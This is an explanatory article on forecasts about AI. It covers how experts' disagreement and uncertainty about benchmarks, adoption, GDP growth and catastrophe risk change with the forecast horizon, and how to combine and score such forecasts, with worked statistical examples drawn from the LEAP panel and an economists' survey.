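# Forecasts about AI: why disagreement grows with the horizon and how to combine them

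## Forecasts about AI, forecast horizons and the two kinds of spread

AI forecasting means making numerical or dated predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects, such as how well a system will score on a test, how much people will use it at work, what it will do to economic growth and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Officials, companies and research funders use these forecasts because they have to make many decisions before the outcome is known. They rarely rely on one person's forecast. Researchers put the same questions to a group and combine the answers into a single figure, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

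A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. Horizons in AI forecasting run from a few months to the end of the century, and people who nearly agree about next year can disagree widely about 2100.

### Four questions, from 2026 to 2100

Forecasts with the shortest horizons are mostly about benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. (METR calls this length a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.) According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected a best result of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public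 expected 3 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Before it closed on May 11, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The two median forecasts were less than half an hour apart, and with more than seven months of the year left, the record had already passed the public's and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

Questions about adoption tend to look a few years ahead. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024. A few months later, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), economists' median forecast for the same year was 10.1%. The medians may differ because of who answered, when they answered or the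 background figures they were shown, so no single panel's median should be treated as "the expert view".

Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI specialists to forecast average annual growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years leading up to 2050. The economists' median was 2.5%, close to the recent rate of 2.4%, and the AI specialists' median was 3.0%. The economists' median rose to 3.5% and the AI specialists' to 5.3% on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

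Questions about disaster have the longest horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as one in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within it. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

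### Panels and superforecasters

A *panel* is the group of people whose forecasts on the same questions an analyst combines. Its make-up matters because a median describes only those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reported on 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about catastrophic risk from AI, made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. Giving them less weight barely changed the aggregate results. Karger and colleagues wrote to 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. They reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which cannot correct for unrecorded traits such as prior interest in AI.

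A *superforecaster* is a person who was highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their advantage persisted over several years of the tournament, but most of its questions concerned events a year or less away, so the results don't show whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2050.

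Panel members can also be AI models. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the experts' figure.

Most of the evidence on long-run disagreement comes from three projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought superforecasters and subject specialists together from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and argue about them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues launched in June 2025, asks its members five or six new questions roughly every month. The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts by Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and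 assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

### The form of an answer

For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster gives a probability. For a quantity such as growth, a forecaster usually gives a *quantile forecast*, which is a few values, each with a stated chance that the outcome will fall below it. LEAP's members typically give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and participants in the study by Karger and colleagues gave the 10th, 50th and 90th on selected questions. Some questions ask only for a best guess, which doesn't show how sure the forecaster was.

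Suppose an economist gives 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of GDP growth in the years up to 2030. These were the median answers among the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. Estimating the chance of growth above 5% requires fitting a distribution to the three points. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecasts. Here, that distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.17 percentage points and gives a 1.6% chance of growth above 5%. The 1.6% follows from the normal distribution's thin tails and was not part of the economist's forecast. A distribution with fatter tails through the same three points would give a higher probability.

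Whether two forecasters disagree a lot about an unlikely catastrophe can depend on whether the analyst compares their probabilities or their *log odds*. Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% are only 0.9 percentage points apart, about as close as 50% and 51%, although one is ten times the other. The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 0, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.1% becomes −6.9. On this scale, the gap between 1% and 0.1% is 2.3, the same as the gap between 50% and 91%.

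### Scoring a forecast

The most common score for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different sources may not be directly comparable.

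The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25.

Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule. The usual one, which is also proper, penalises each reported percentile by its distance from the outcome, with different rates for outcomes above and below it. For a 25th percentile, the penalty per unit of distance is three times as large when the outcome is below the reported value as when it is above, because only a quarter of the probability should lie below that value.

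Neither rule can grade a forecast about 2100 in time to be useful. Even on questions that resolve soon, it takes many questions to distinguish forecasters of rare events by their Brier scores, because when the event doesn't occur, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.000001.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

A panel's combined forecast can be wide because of *disagreement*, which is how far apart different people's central forecasts are, or *uncertainty*, which is how wide one person's own range of outcomes is. Readers can easily mistake one for the other in LEAP's question about work hours in 2030, where the two ranges were almost the same. A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more, which is disagreement. The median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which is uncertainty.

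A hypothetical example with two forecasters of GDP growth in 2050 illustrates the two kinds of spread. In the first case, one expects 2% and the other 6%, each with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so both are confident but they disagree widely. In the second case, both expect 4% and both are very unsure. An analyst can pool the forecasts by picking one forecaster at random and drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. By the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled distribution equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the central forecasts.

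| | Confident and far apart | Unsure and in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecasts | 2% and 6% | 4% and 4% |
| Each person's standard deviation | 0.5 points | 2.06 points |
| Average individual variance (uncertainty) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Variance of the central forecasts (disagreement) | 4.00 | 0 |
| Variance of the pooled distribution | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Share of variance from disagreement | 94% | 0% |
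| Pooled 10th to 90th percentile | 1.6% to 6.4% | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Pooled chance of growth between 3% and 5% | 2% | 37% |

The two panels have nearly the same pooled variance and nearly the same range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. But the confident pair place almost no probability between 3% and 5%, while the unsure pair place more than a third of theirs there. If someone could establish which of the confident forecasters was right, the pooled standard deviation would drop from 2.06 points to 0.5. The unsure pair have no such dispute to settle, so only new evidence about the economy would narrow their range.

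The *between-forecaster share* is the share of pooled variance that comes from disagreement. Real panels fall between the two extremes, and in LEAP's first three surveys the share averaged about half. It can be calculated only for forecasts of quantities. On a yes-or-no question, each person gives a single probability that already includes their uncertainty, so disagreement is the only spread left to measure.

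### Why the combiner has to know the cause

If two people give 55% and 65% for an event next year, the average of the probabilities is 60%. Averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 60.1%, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters much more when the forecasts are far apart. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people whom the organisers brought together because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Averaging those two probabilities gives 10.1%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the averaging method, though most panels are less polarised than this one.

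The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. For the confident pair in the table, pooling the distributions gives a 42% chance of growth above 5.5% in 2050. Averaging their percentiles instead gives a single bell curve around 4%, and the chance falls to 0.1%. For the unsure pair, both methods give 23%. The choice of method matters when forecasters disagree but hardly matters when they are merely uncertain, so a choice that makes little difference for next year's benchmarks may determine the result for 2050.

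Choosing between the two answers requires some idea of why the forecasters differ. If they have read the question differently, any average blends answers to two questions, and the question needs clearer wording. If one of them has seen evidence that the other has not, they should share it before anyone averages. If they have the same evidence and still differ about, say, how fast an economy can change, the combiner must choose how much weight each view deserves. This last kind of disagreement does seem to exist. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked at forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They trace part of the dispute to differing definitions, but find that colleagues with similar backgrounds and the same data still reach very different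 views.

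## Measuring how disagreement changes with the horizon

An analyst combining forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2050 needs to know whether the panel's disagreement grows from one date to the next, because the averaging method matters most where disagreement is large. Disagreement can grow in the sense that the members' central forecasts move further apart, or in the sense that it accounts for a larger share of the panel's total spread. The first can happen without the second if each member's own uncertainty grows just as fast.

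### One panel, one variable, several dates

A fair test keeps the people and the variable the same and changes only the date. Each forecaster gives quantiles for every date, and the analyst fits a distribution to each set of quantiles. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to quantities with both a lower and an upper bound, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution to quantities with only one bound, such as money invested. For each person, they choose the distribution whose quartiles are closest to the reported ones. They then average the distributions using the survey weights, which produces a *linear pool*.

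The last step splits the variance of the pool. Let forecaster *i* have weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and a fitted distribution with mean *μ*ᵢ and variance *σ*ᵢ². The pooled mean *μ̄* is the weighted average of the individual means. The law of total variance then states:

Var(*Y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ̄*)²

The left-hand sum measures uncertainty and the right-hand sum measures disagreement. To see why the formula holds, suppose we pick forecaster *i* with probability *w*ᵢ and draw an outcome *Y* from that person's distribution. The average of *Y*² for that forecaster is *σ*ᵢ² + *μ*ᵢ², so for the whole panel it is Σ *w*ᵢ(*σ*ᵢ² + *μ*ᵢ²). Subtracting *μ̄*² gives the variance of *Y*, which is Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² plus the variance of the means, Σ *w*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ² − *μ̄*².

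Multiplying the pooled standard deviation by the square root of the between-forecaster share gives disagreement in the units of the question. For example, if the pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points and the share is 47%, the central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

The split depends partly on the curve the analyst fits to each person's forecast. Half of each person's probability lies outside the quartiles that LEAP collects, and the curve determines how far out it reaches. Suppose normal curves give disagreement a 50% share of the total variance. If the analyst instead fits Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, through the same quartiles, every individual variance rises by a factor of 2.3 and disagreement's share falls to 30%. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. A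 change in the share between dates is more trustworthy than its level, provided the analyst uses the same type of curve for each date.

The variance of a set of forecasts is how much averaging them reduces squared error, on average, compared with picking one forecaster at random. Suppose two forecasters expect growth of 2% and 6%, and growth turns out to be 5%. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, while the average forecast of 4% has a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the variance of the two forecasts. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) extends several results about linear pools from squared error to a wider family of scoring rules. One of these is the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a whole distribution and is less sensitive to extreme values than squared error.

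### Comparisons that mislead

Forecasters can seem to agree about next year and differ a hundredfold about 2100 only because they were asked different questions, perhaps about a benchmark score next year and human extinction by 2100. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% in every year, and another puts it at 0.002%. Their cumulative probabilities are 0.8% and 0.008% over the four years to 2030, and 13.8% and 0.15% by 2100. The ratio between them is about 100 for 2030 and 93 for 2100, so the forecasters already disagree a hundredfold about the near future. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 0.8 to 13.6.

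The spread between percentage forecasts also widens for an arithmetical reason. When every forecast is close to zero, the forecasts can't be far apart. If a panel's mean forecast is *m*%, the standard deviation of its members' forecasts can't exceed √(*m*(100 − *m*)) points. That limit is 12.5 points for a mean of 1.6% and 43 points for a mean of 25%, so it more than triples as the mean forecast for a new technology rises from almost nobody to a quarter of the market.

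When AI systems are about to master a benchmark, forecasts crowd together just below 100%. Suppose one person gives even odds that AI will pass some milestone by 2040, another gives even odds by 2050, and their probability curves have the same S-shape.

| | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecaster | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Later forecaster | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 46 | 10 |
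| Gap in log odds | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The forecasts differ by ten years at every horizon. Measured in percentage points, the disagreement appears to widen and then vanish, while in log odds it stays constant.

In LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of hard, original mathematics problems, disagreement grew with the horizon in log odds but hardly at all in percentage points. In 2025, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts for the best score ranged from 41% to 70% for the end of 2027 and from 60% to 90% for the end of 2030. The gap grew from 29 to 30 percentage points, but from 1.2 to 1.8 in log odds, an increase of half. At the lower end of the 2030 range, 40% of the problems would remain unsolved, compared with 10% at the upper end, a fourfold difference that the gap in percentage points doesn't show.

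When a question asks for the year an event will happen, the spread of forecasters' median years is a single number, so an analyst can't use it to measure how disagreement changes with the horizon. The answers first need converting into probabilities that the event happens by particular dates. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a 25% chance of its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. An analyst who did this for each member could compare the panel's spread at each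 date.

### LEAP's experts at two or three dates

LEAP comes close to the fair test. Murphy and colleagues asked about general AI progress in the first wave, scientific discovery in the second, and adoption and social effects in the third. Many questions cover two or three dates, and each member answers for all of them in the same survey, so comparisons between dates involve the same people. The respondents may differ between questions from different waves, because 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first. The researchers dropped answers with quantiles in the wrong order and raised forecasts that put a future FrontierMath record below the existing one, but such corrections affected fewer than 1% of forecasts.

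The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question. For each question, experts wrote an explanation and gave up to nine numbers, so some of the distant forecasts may be rough.

LEAP's average between-forecaster share of about half mixes short and long horizons, so the results for separate dates are more useful here. Murphy and colleagues give these in a table for two questions: the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide, and the share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

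| Question and year | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Width in points | Upper end ÷ lower end | Between-forecaster share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving trips, 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 17.4 | 7.4 | 47% |
| Self-driving trips, 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 39.3 | 6.7 | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 5.7 | 6.2 | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 13.3 | 6.5 | 59% |
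| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 45.4 | 6.4 | 52% |

For drug sales, the pooled range grows eightfold in percentage points between 2027 and 2040, but its upper end is always a little over six times its lower end, so it doesn't widen proportionally. The between-forecaster share stays at 59% and then falls to 52%, so individual uncertainty grows at least as fast as disagreement. For self-driving cars, the range more than doubles in percentage points between 2027 and 2030, while the ratio of its upper end to its lower end falls slightly and the between-forecaster share doesn't change.

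The high share for drug sales may partly reflect the wording. Some experts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while others doubted that older statistical methods would count. Such a difference would cause disagreement at every date, including the nearest.

The between-forecaster share did rise on the question about work hours, from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Disagreement therefore grew about four and a half times, from about 3.4 points to 15, while the typical individual's uncertainty grew about three and a half times, from 4.6 points to 16. The share thus rose clearly on one of the three LEAP questions with a published series of shares and did not rise on the other two.

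All these comparisons come from asking about several dates at one time. LEAP has also begun to ask about the same date repeatedly as it approaches. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave, can't help with this because its topics were new to the panel. But in the eighth wave the institute repeated a question from the first, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The scale runs from 5, for a successful product in its category, to 10, for an event that alters the fate of the planet. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share of experts who thought level 8, comparable to electricity, was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. This increased agreement is only weak evidence that disagreement shrinks as a date comes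 closer, because nine months is a small part of a fifteen-year horizon and the shift could be a reaction to recent AI progress.

### Economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050

The survey by Karger and colleagues has longer horizons and covers variables that economists have measured for decades. Its five groups of respondents were economists, staff of organisations that develop frontier AI models, policy researchers at US think tanks and research institutions, superforecasters, and members of the public. The economists were people who publish on AI, speakers at major conferences on AI and the economy, and faculty at top-100 economics departments.

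Everyone forecast several economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, including GDP growth, productivity growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts differed more within each group than between groups.

The researchers split the variance in the economists' forecasts, and the share due to differences between forecasters rose from 2030 to 2050 for all five outcomes. The size of the rise varied, as GDP growth and participation show. The individual standard deviations below follow from the other figures by the law of total variance, and all figures in points are approximate.

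| Economists' forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth: between-forecaster share | 16% | 20% |
| GDP growth: standard deviation of central forecasts | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| GDP growth: typical individual standard deviation | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Participation: between-forecaster share | 12% | 40% |
| Participation: standard deviation of central forecasts | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
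| Participation: typical individual standard deviation | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |

For GDP growth, disagreement and uncertainty grew at similar rates, so the share rose only from 16% to 20%. In a panel of this size, a few economists with extreme forecasts could produce that rise. The rise for participation would be much harder to explain that way. Disagreement about participation was three times as large for 2050 as at the shorter horizon, while the typical economist's own uncertainty was only about 40% larger.

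Even in 2050, economists' individual uncertainty accounts for most of the variance in both outcomes. The shares are lower than LEAP's, but the two surveys aren't directly comparable. LEAP's quartiles cover less of each person's range than this survey's 10th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers fitted different curves to each.

### Pace of AI progress or its economic effects

Two economists who disagree about growth in 2050 may expect different AI systems, or they may expect the same systems to have different effects. To separate these possibilities, Karger and colleagues' survey described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030.

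- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go wherever human drivers can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers compress years of research into months or days.

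Each participant gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the economic outcomes on the assumption that it came about. The average economist gave 61.4% to the moderate and rapid scenarios together. (LEAP's first wave had instead asked members to predict which scenario other members would choose, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many probably misread the question.)

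An economist's overall forecast should roughly equal the average of their three conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities they assign to the scenarios. Overall forecasts can therefore differ because economists disagree about pace (the probabilities) or about effects (the conditional forecasts). Karger and colleagues found that most of the economists' disagreement about long-run outcomes comes from disagreement about effects, and little from disagreement about pace.

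A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose every economist used the median forecasts for growth around 2050, expecting 3.5% after rapid progress and the overall median of 2.5% otherwise. An economist who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would then forecast 2.6%, and one who gave it a 50% chance would forecast 3.0%. These forecasts differ by only 0.4 points, whereas actual forecasts one standard deviation above and below the average differ by 2 points.

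In the same calculation for participation, differing views about the pace of AI progress could explain more of the disagreement. The economists' median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario was 55%, compared with about 62% today. If participation stayed at 62% outside that scenario, the same two economists would forecast 61.3% and 58.5%. This 2.8-point gap is still much smaller than the 8.6-point gap between economists one standard deviation above and below the average.

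Karger and colleagues also found that the economists' forecasts were fairly tightly clustered overall but spread out when the economists assumed rapid progress. If the economists disagreed mainly about the pace of progress, assuming the same pace should have brought their forecasts closer together.

The opposite view, which the researchers attribute most clearly to Cunningham (2025), is that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will advance. On this view, a sceptic and an enthusiast who pictured the same AI systems would make similar growth forecasts. Published estimates partly support this. Karger and colleagues sort the research on growth by how much human work each author expects AI to replace. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity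 growth, based on the tasks he thinks it can realistically take over in the near term. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. These estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

The survey improves on such comparisons because every participant read the same descriptions of AI. But as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, people may interpret the same scenario differently. One economist might take the rapid scenario to mean cheap robots in every workplace, while another imagines brilliant software and few robots. Their growth forecasts would differ because they had different AI in mind, but the difference would count as disagreement about economic effects. To limit this, the researchers told participants that the scenarios described capabilities,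 not adoption, and that a capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They also told participants who expected faster progress in some areas than in others to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. This let those participants choose an answer, but people who chose the same scenario could still have different AI in mind.

Another problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume slow progress up to 2030 may expect very different AI systems by 2045, and the split counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. This probably exaggerates the role of effects in the 2050 forecasts, and more so for the slow scenario than for the rapid one, in which AI has already surpassed people at most tasks. There is good evidence that economists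 who agreed about progress up to 2030 would still disagree widely about 2050. This finding is weaker evidence against Cunningham's broader claim, which a survey could test better by also describing what AI can do in the 2040s.

### Which widening survives a change of scale

Murphy and colleagues also report the range that covers the middle half of the experts' central forecasts for each date. Unlike the pooled ranges, these ranges measure disagreement alone and don't depend on fitted curves. The table compares them at the earliest and latest dates for seven questions on three scales: the difference between the ends of the range in the question's own units, the ratio between the ends, and their difference in log odds.

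| Question | Dates | Middle half of central forecasts | Gap | Ratio | Log odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours with generative AI | 2025, 2030 | 3–5.1%, 9–30% | 2.1, 21 points | 1.7, 3.3 | 0.55, 1.47 |
| Best FrontierMath score | 2025, 2030 | 27.3–37.5%, 60–90% | 10.2, 30 points | 1.4, 1.5 | 0.47, 1.79 |
| Private AI investment | 2027, 2030 | $169–268bn, $196–400bn | $99bn, $204bn | 1.6, 2.0 | – |
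| Adults using AI companions daily | 2027, 2040 | 8–15%, 16–40% | 7, 24 points | 1.9, 2.5 | 0.71, 1.25 |
| AI's share of US electricity | 2027, 2040 | 3–6.4%, 8–19.7% | 3.4, 11.7 points | 2.1, 2.5 | 0.79, 1.04 |
| Self-driving share of ride-hailing | 2027, 2030 | 3–15%, 10–40% | 12, 30 points | 5.0, 4.0 | 1.74, 1.79 |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales | 2027, 2040 | 0.5–4.1%, 10–50% | 3.6, 40 points | 8.2, 5.0 | 2.14, 2.20 |

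Disagreement widens on all seven questions when measured in each question's own units. It also widens on every applicable scale for work hours, AI companions, investment and, more modestly, electricity. For self-driving cars and drug sales, it doesn't widen in log odds, and the ratio falls. For FrontierMath, it widens sharply in log odds but hardly at all as a ratio. Log odds are the better guide there, because the gap is then the same whether the analyst counts solved or unsolved problems. LEAP's yes-or-no question about AI helping to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics resembles drug sales. The gap grew from 17 percentage points for 2027 to about 50 for 2040, but only from 2.1 to 2.3 in log odds.

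Where disagreement does still widen, much of the widening happens early. For work hours, the log odds gap was 0.55 for the end of 2025, only months away, then 1.21 for 2027 and 1.47 for 2030. For FrontierMath it was 0.47, 1.20 and 1.79. Disagreement may therefore grow more between forecasts a few months ahead and two years ahead than between forecasts two and five years ahead.

Log odds can be misleading for probabilities near zero. For drug sales in 2027, a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 0.5% or less. If the 0.5% had been 0.3%, the log odds gap for 2027 would have been 2.65 instead of 2.14, and disagreement would seem to narrow by 2040. Few people think hard about the difference between 0.3% and 0.5% in a survey that takes eight minutes a question, so a finding that disagreement widens or narrows deserves little weight if it depends on fractions of a percentage point.

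The choice of scale matters less for the economists' disagreement about participation. That disagreement grows roughly threefold in percentage points, ratios or log odds, because participation is about 62%, far from both 0 and 100. For GDP growth, the result depends on whether disagreement is measured in the growth rate or in the size of the economy. Suppose one economist always forecasts growth of 2.5% a year and another 3.5%. Their disagreement about the growth rate stays at one percentage point, but their forecasts for the size of the economy are 4% apart after four years and 26% apart after 24. Both measures are correct, and an analyst should use the quantity the decision depends on.

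The evidence that disagreement widens is therefore strongest for participation, work hours, AI companions and investment. For drug sales and self-driving cars, the widening comes from measuring small percentages in percentage points. Forecasts on these questions stop at 2040 in LEAP and at 2050 in the economists' survey, so neither survey shows whether disagreement keeps growing until 2100.

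## Information, models and priors as causes of long-run disagreement

People who disagree about 2050 may differ in their information (what they think is true today), their models (how they expect the present to lead to the future) or their priors (what they believed before looking at the evidence, such as a long-run growth rate). How much each matters depends on the horizon, which helps explain why disagreement widened on some LEAP questions and not on others. This can also help an analyst tell which cause is at work.

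### Differences in growth rates

Suppose two people agree on how much companies spend on AI today, but one expects spending to grow by 20% a year and the other by 40%. The higher forecast is 17% above the lower one after one year and 4.7 times as high after ten. The natural logarithm of their ratio grows in proportion to the horizon, from 0.154 after one year to 1.54 after ten. If the two people agreed on growth but one thought today's spending was 17% higher, their forecasts would stay 17% apart at every horizon.

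Most panels disagree about both. Let *x* be a forecaster's estimate of the present level, in logarithms, and *g* the growth they expect each year. Their forecast at horizon *h* is *x* + *gh*. If the errors in *x* and *g* are unrelated across the panel, the variance of the forecasts is

Var(*x*) + *h*² Var(*g*)

Suppose forecasters' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 for the present level and 0.08 for yearly growth. At one year, 93% of the variance in their forecasts comes from disagreement about the present level. The two sources contribute equally a little before year four, and by year ten disagreement about growth accounts for 88%.

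Whether disagreement also takes up a larger *share* of the pooled variance depends on how unsure each person is about growth. Suppose everyone expects random yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.2 but feels certain of their own growth rate. Individual variance then grows in proportion to *h*, while disagreement grows with *h*². If forecasters agree about the present, disagreement's share rises from 14% at one year to 62% at ten and approaches 100%. If each person's uncertainty about their growth rate instead matches the spread of growth rates across the panel, the share is 38% at ten years and never passes 50%. If disagreement keeps taking a larger share of the total, the forecasters are probably too sure of their own trends.

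The same reasoning applies to the log odds of a percentage, although the percentage itself can't grow exponentially for long. An S-shaped adoption curve is a straight line in log odds, so when people disagree about the speed of adoption, the gap between their forecasts grows in proportion to the horizon. If they disagree only about dates, as in the earlier milestone example, the gap stays the same. In LEAP, the log odds gap for AI-discovered drugs was hardly larger for 2040 than for 2027, although the horizon was six or seven times as long. Disagreement about speed alone would have made the 2040 gap far larger, so the experts seem to disagree mostly about where things stand now or when growth will start.

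### Returning to a long-run average

Other quantities drift back to a long-run average after a disturbance, as GDP growth and inflation roughly do. Let *m* be the average a forecaster expects in the long run, *x* their estimate of the present value, and *f* the persistence, which is the fraction of the gap between *x* and *m* that survives each year. The forecast at horizon *h* is

*m* + *f*ʰ(*x* − *m*) = (1 − *f*ʰ)*m* + *f*ʰ*x*

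With growth of 4% now, a long-run average of 2% and *f* = 0.8, the forecast is 3.6% for next year and 2.2% for ten years ahead. The right-hand side shows that the forecast is a weighted average of the prior and the present estimate, and that the weight moves to the prior as the horizon lengthens. If everyone uses the same *f*, and *m* and *x* are unrelated across the panel, the variance of the forecasts is

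(1 − *f*ʰ)² Var(*m*) + *f*²ʰ Var(*x*)

The table shows this for *f* = 0.8 and two panels. The first panel disagrees more about the long run, with standard deviations of 1 for *m* and 0.5 for *x*. The second has standard deviations of 0.5 for *m* and 1 for *x*.

| Horizon | Long run more disputed: standard deviation of forecasts | Share of variance from priors | Present more disputed: standard deviation of forecasts | Share of variance from priors |
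|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 | 20% | 0.81 | 2% |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 56% | 0.66 | 7% |
| 5 years | 0.69 | 94% | 0.47 | 51% |
| 10 years | 0.89 | over 99% | 0.46 | 95% |

As the horizon extends to ten years, disagreement doubles in one panel and almost halves in the other. In both panels, nearly all the disagreement at year ten comes from priors. When disagreement shrinks with the horizon, people can therefore still have different views of the long run, but they disagree even more about the present.

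If people who are optimistic about the present are also optimistic about the long run, the variance gains a term, 2*f*ʰ(1 − *f*ʰ) Cov(*m*, *x*), which adds most at middle horizons. Forecasters may also disagree about *f*, which is a difference in models. Suppose two people agree that a growth rate is now 10 points above its long-run average, but one expects 90% of the excess to survive each year and the other expects 60%. Their forecasts are 3 points apart after one year, 5.1 after three, 3.4 after ten and 1.2 after twenty. This kind of disagreement is largest at middle horizons, so a survey with questions only about next year and the distant future could miss it.

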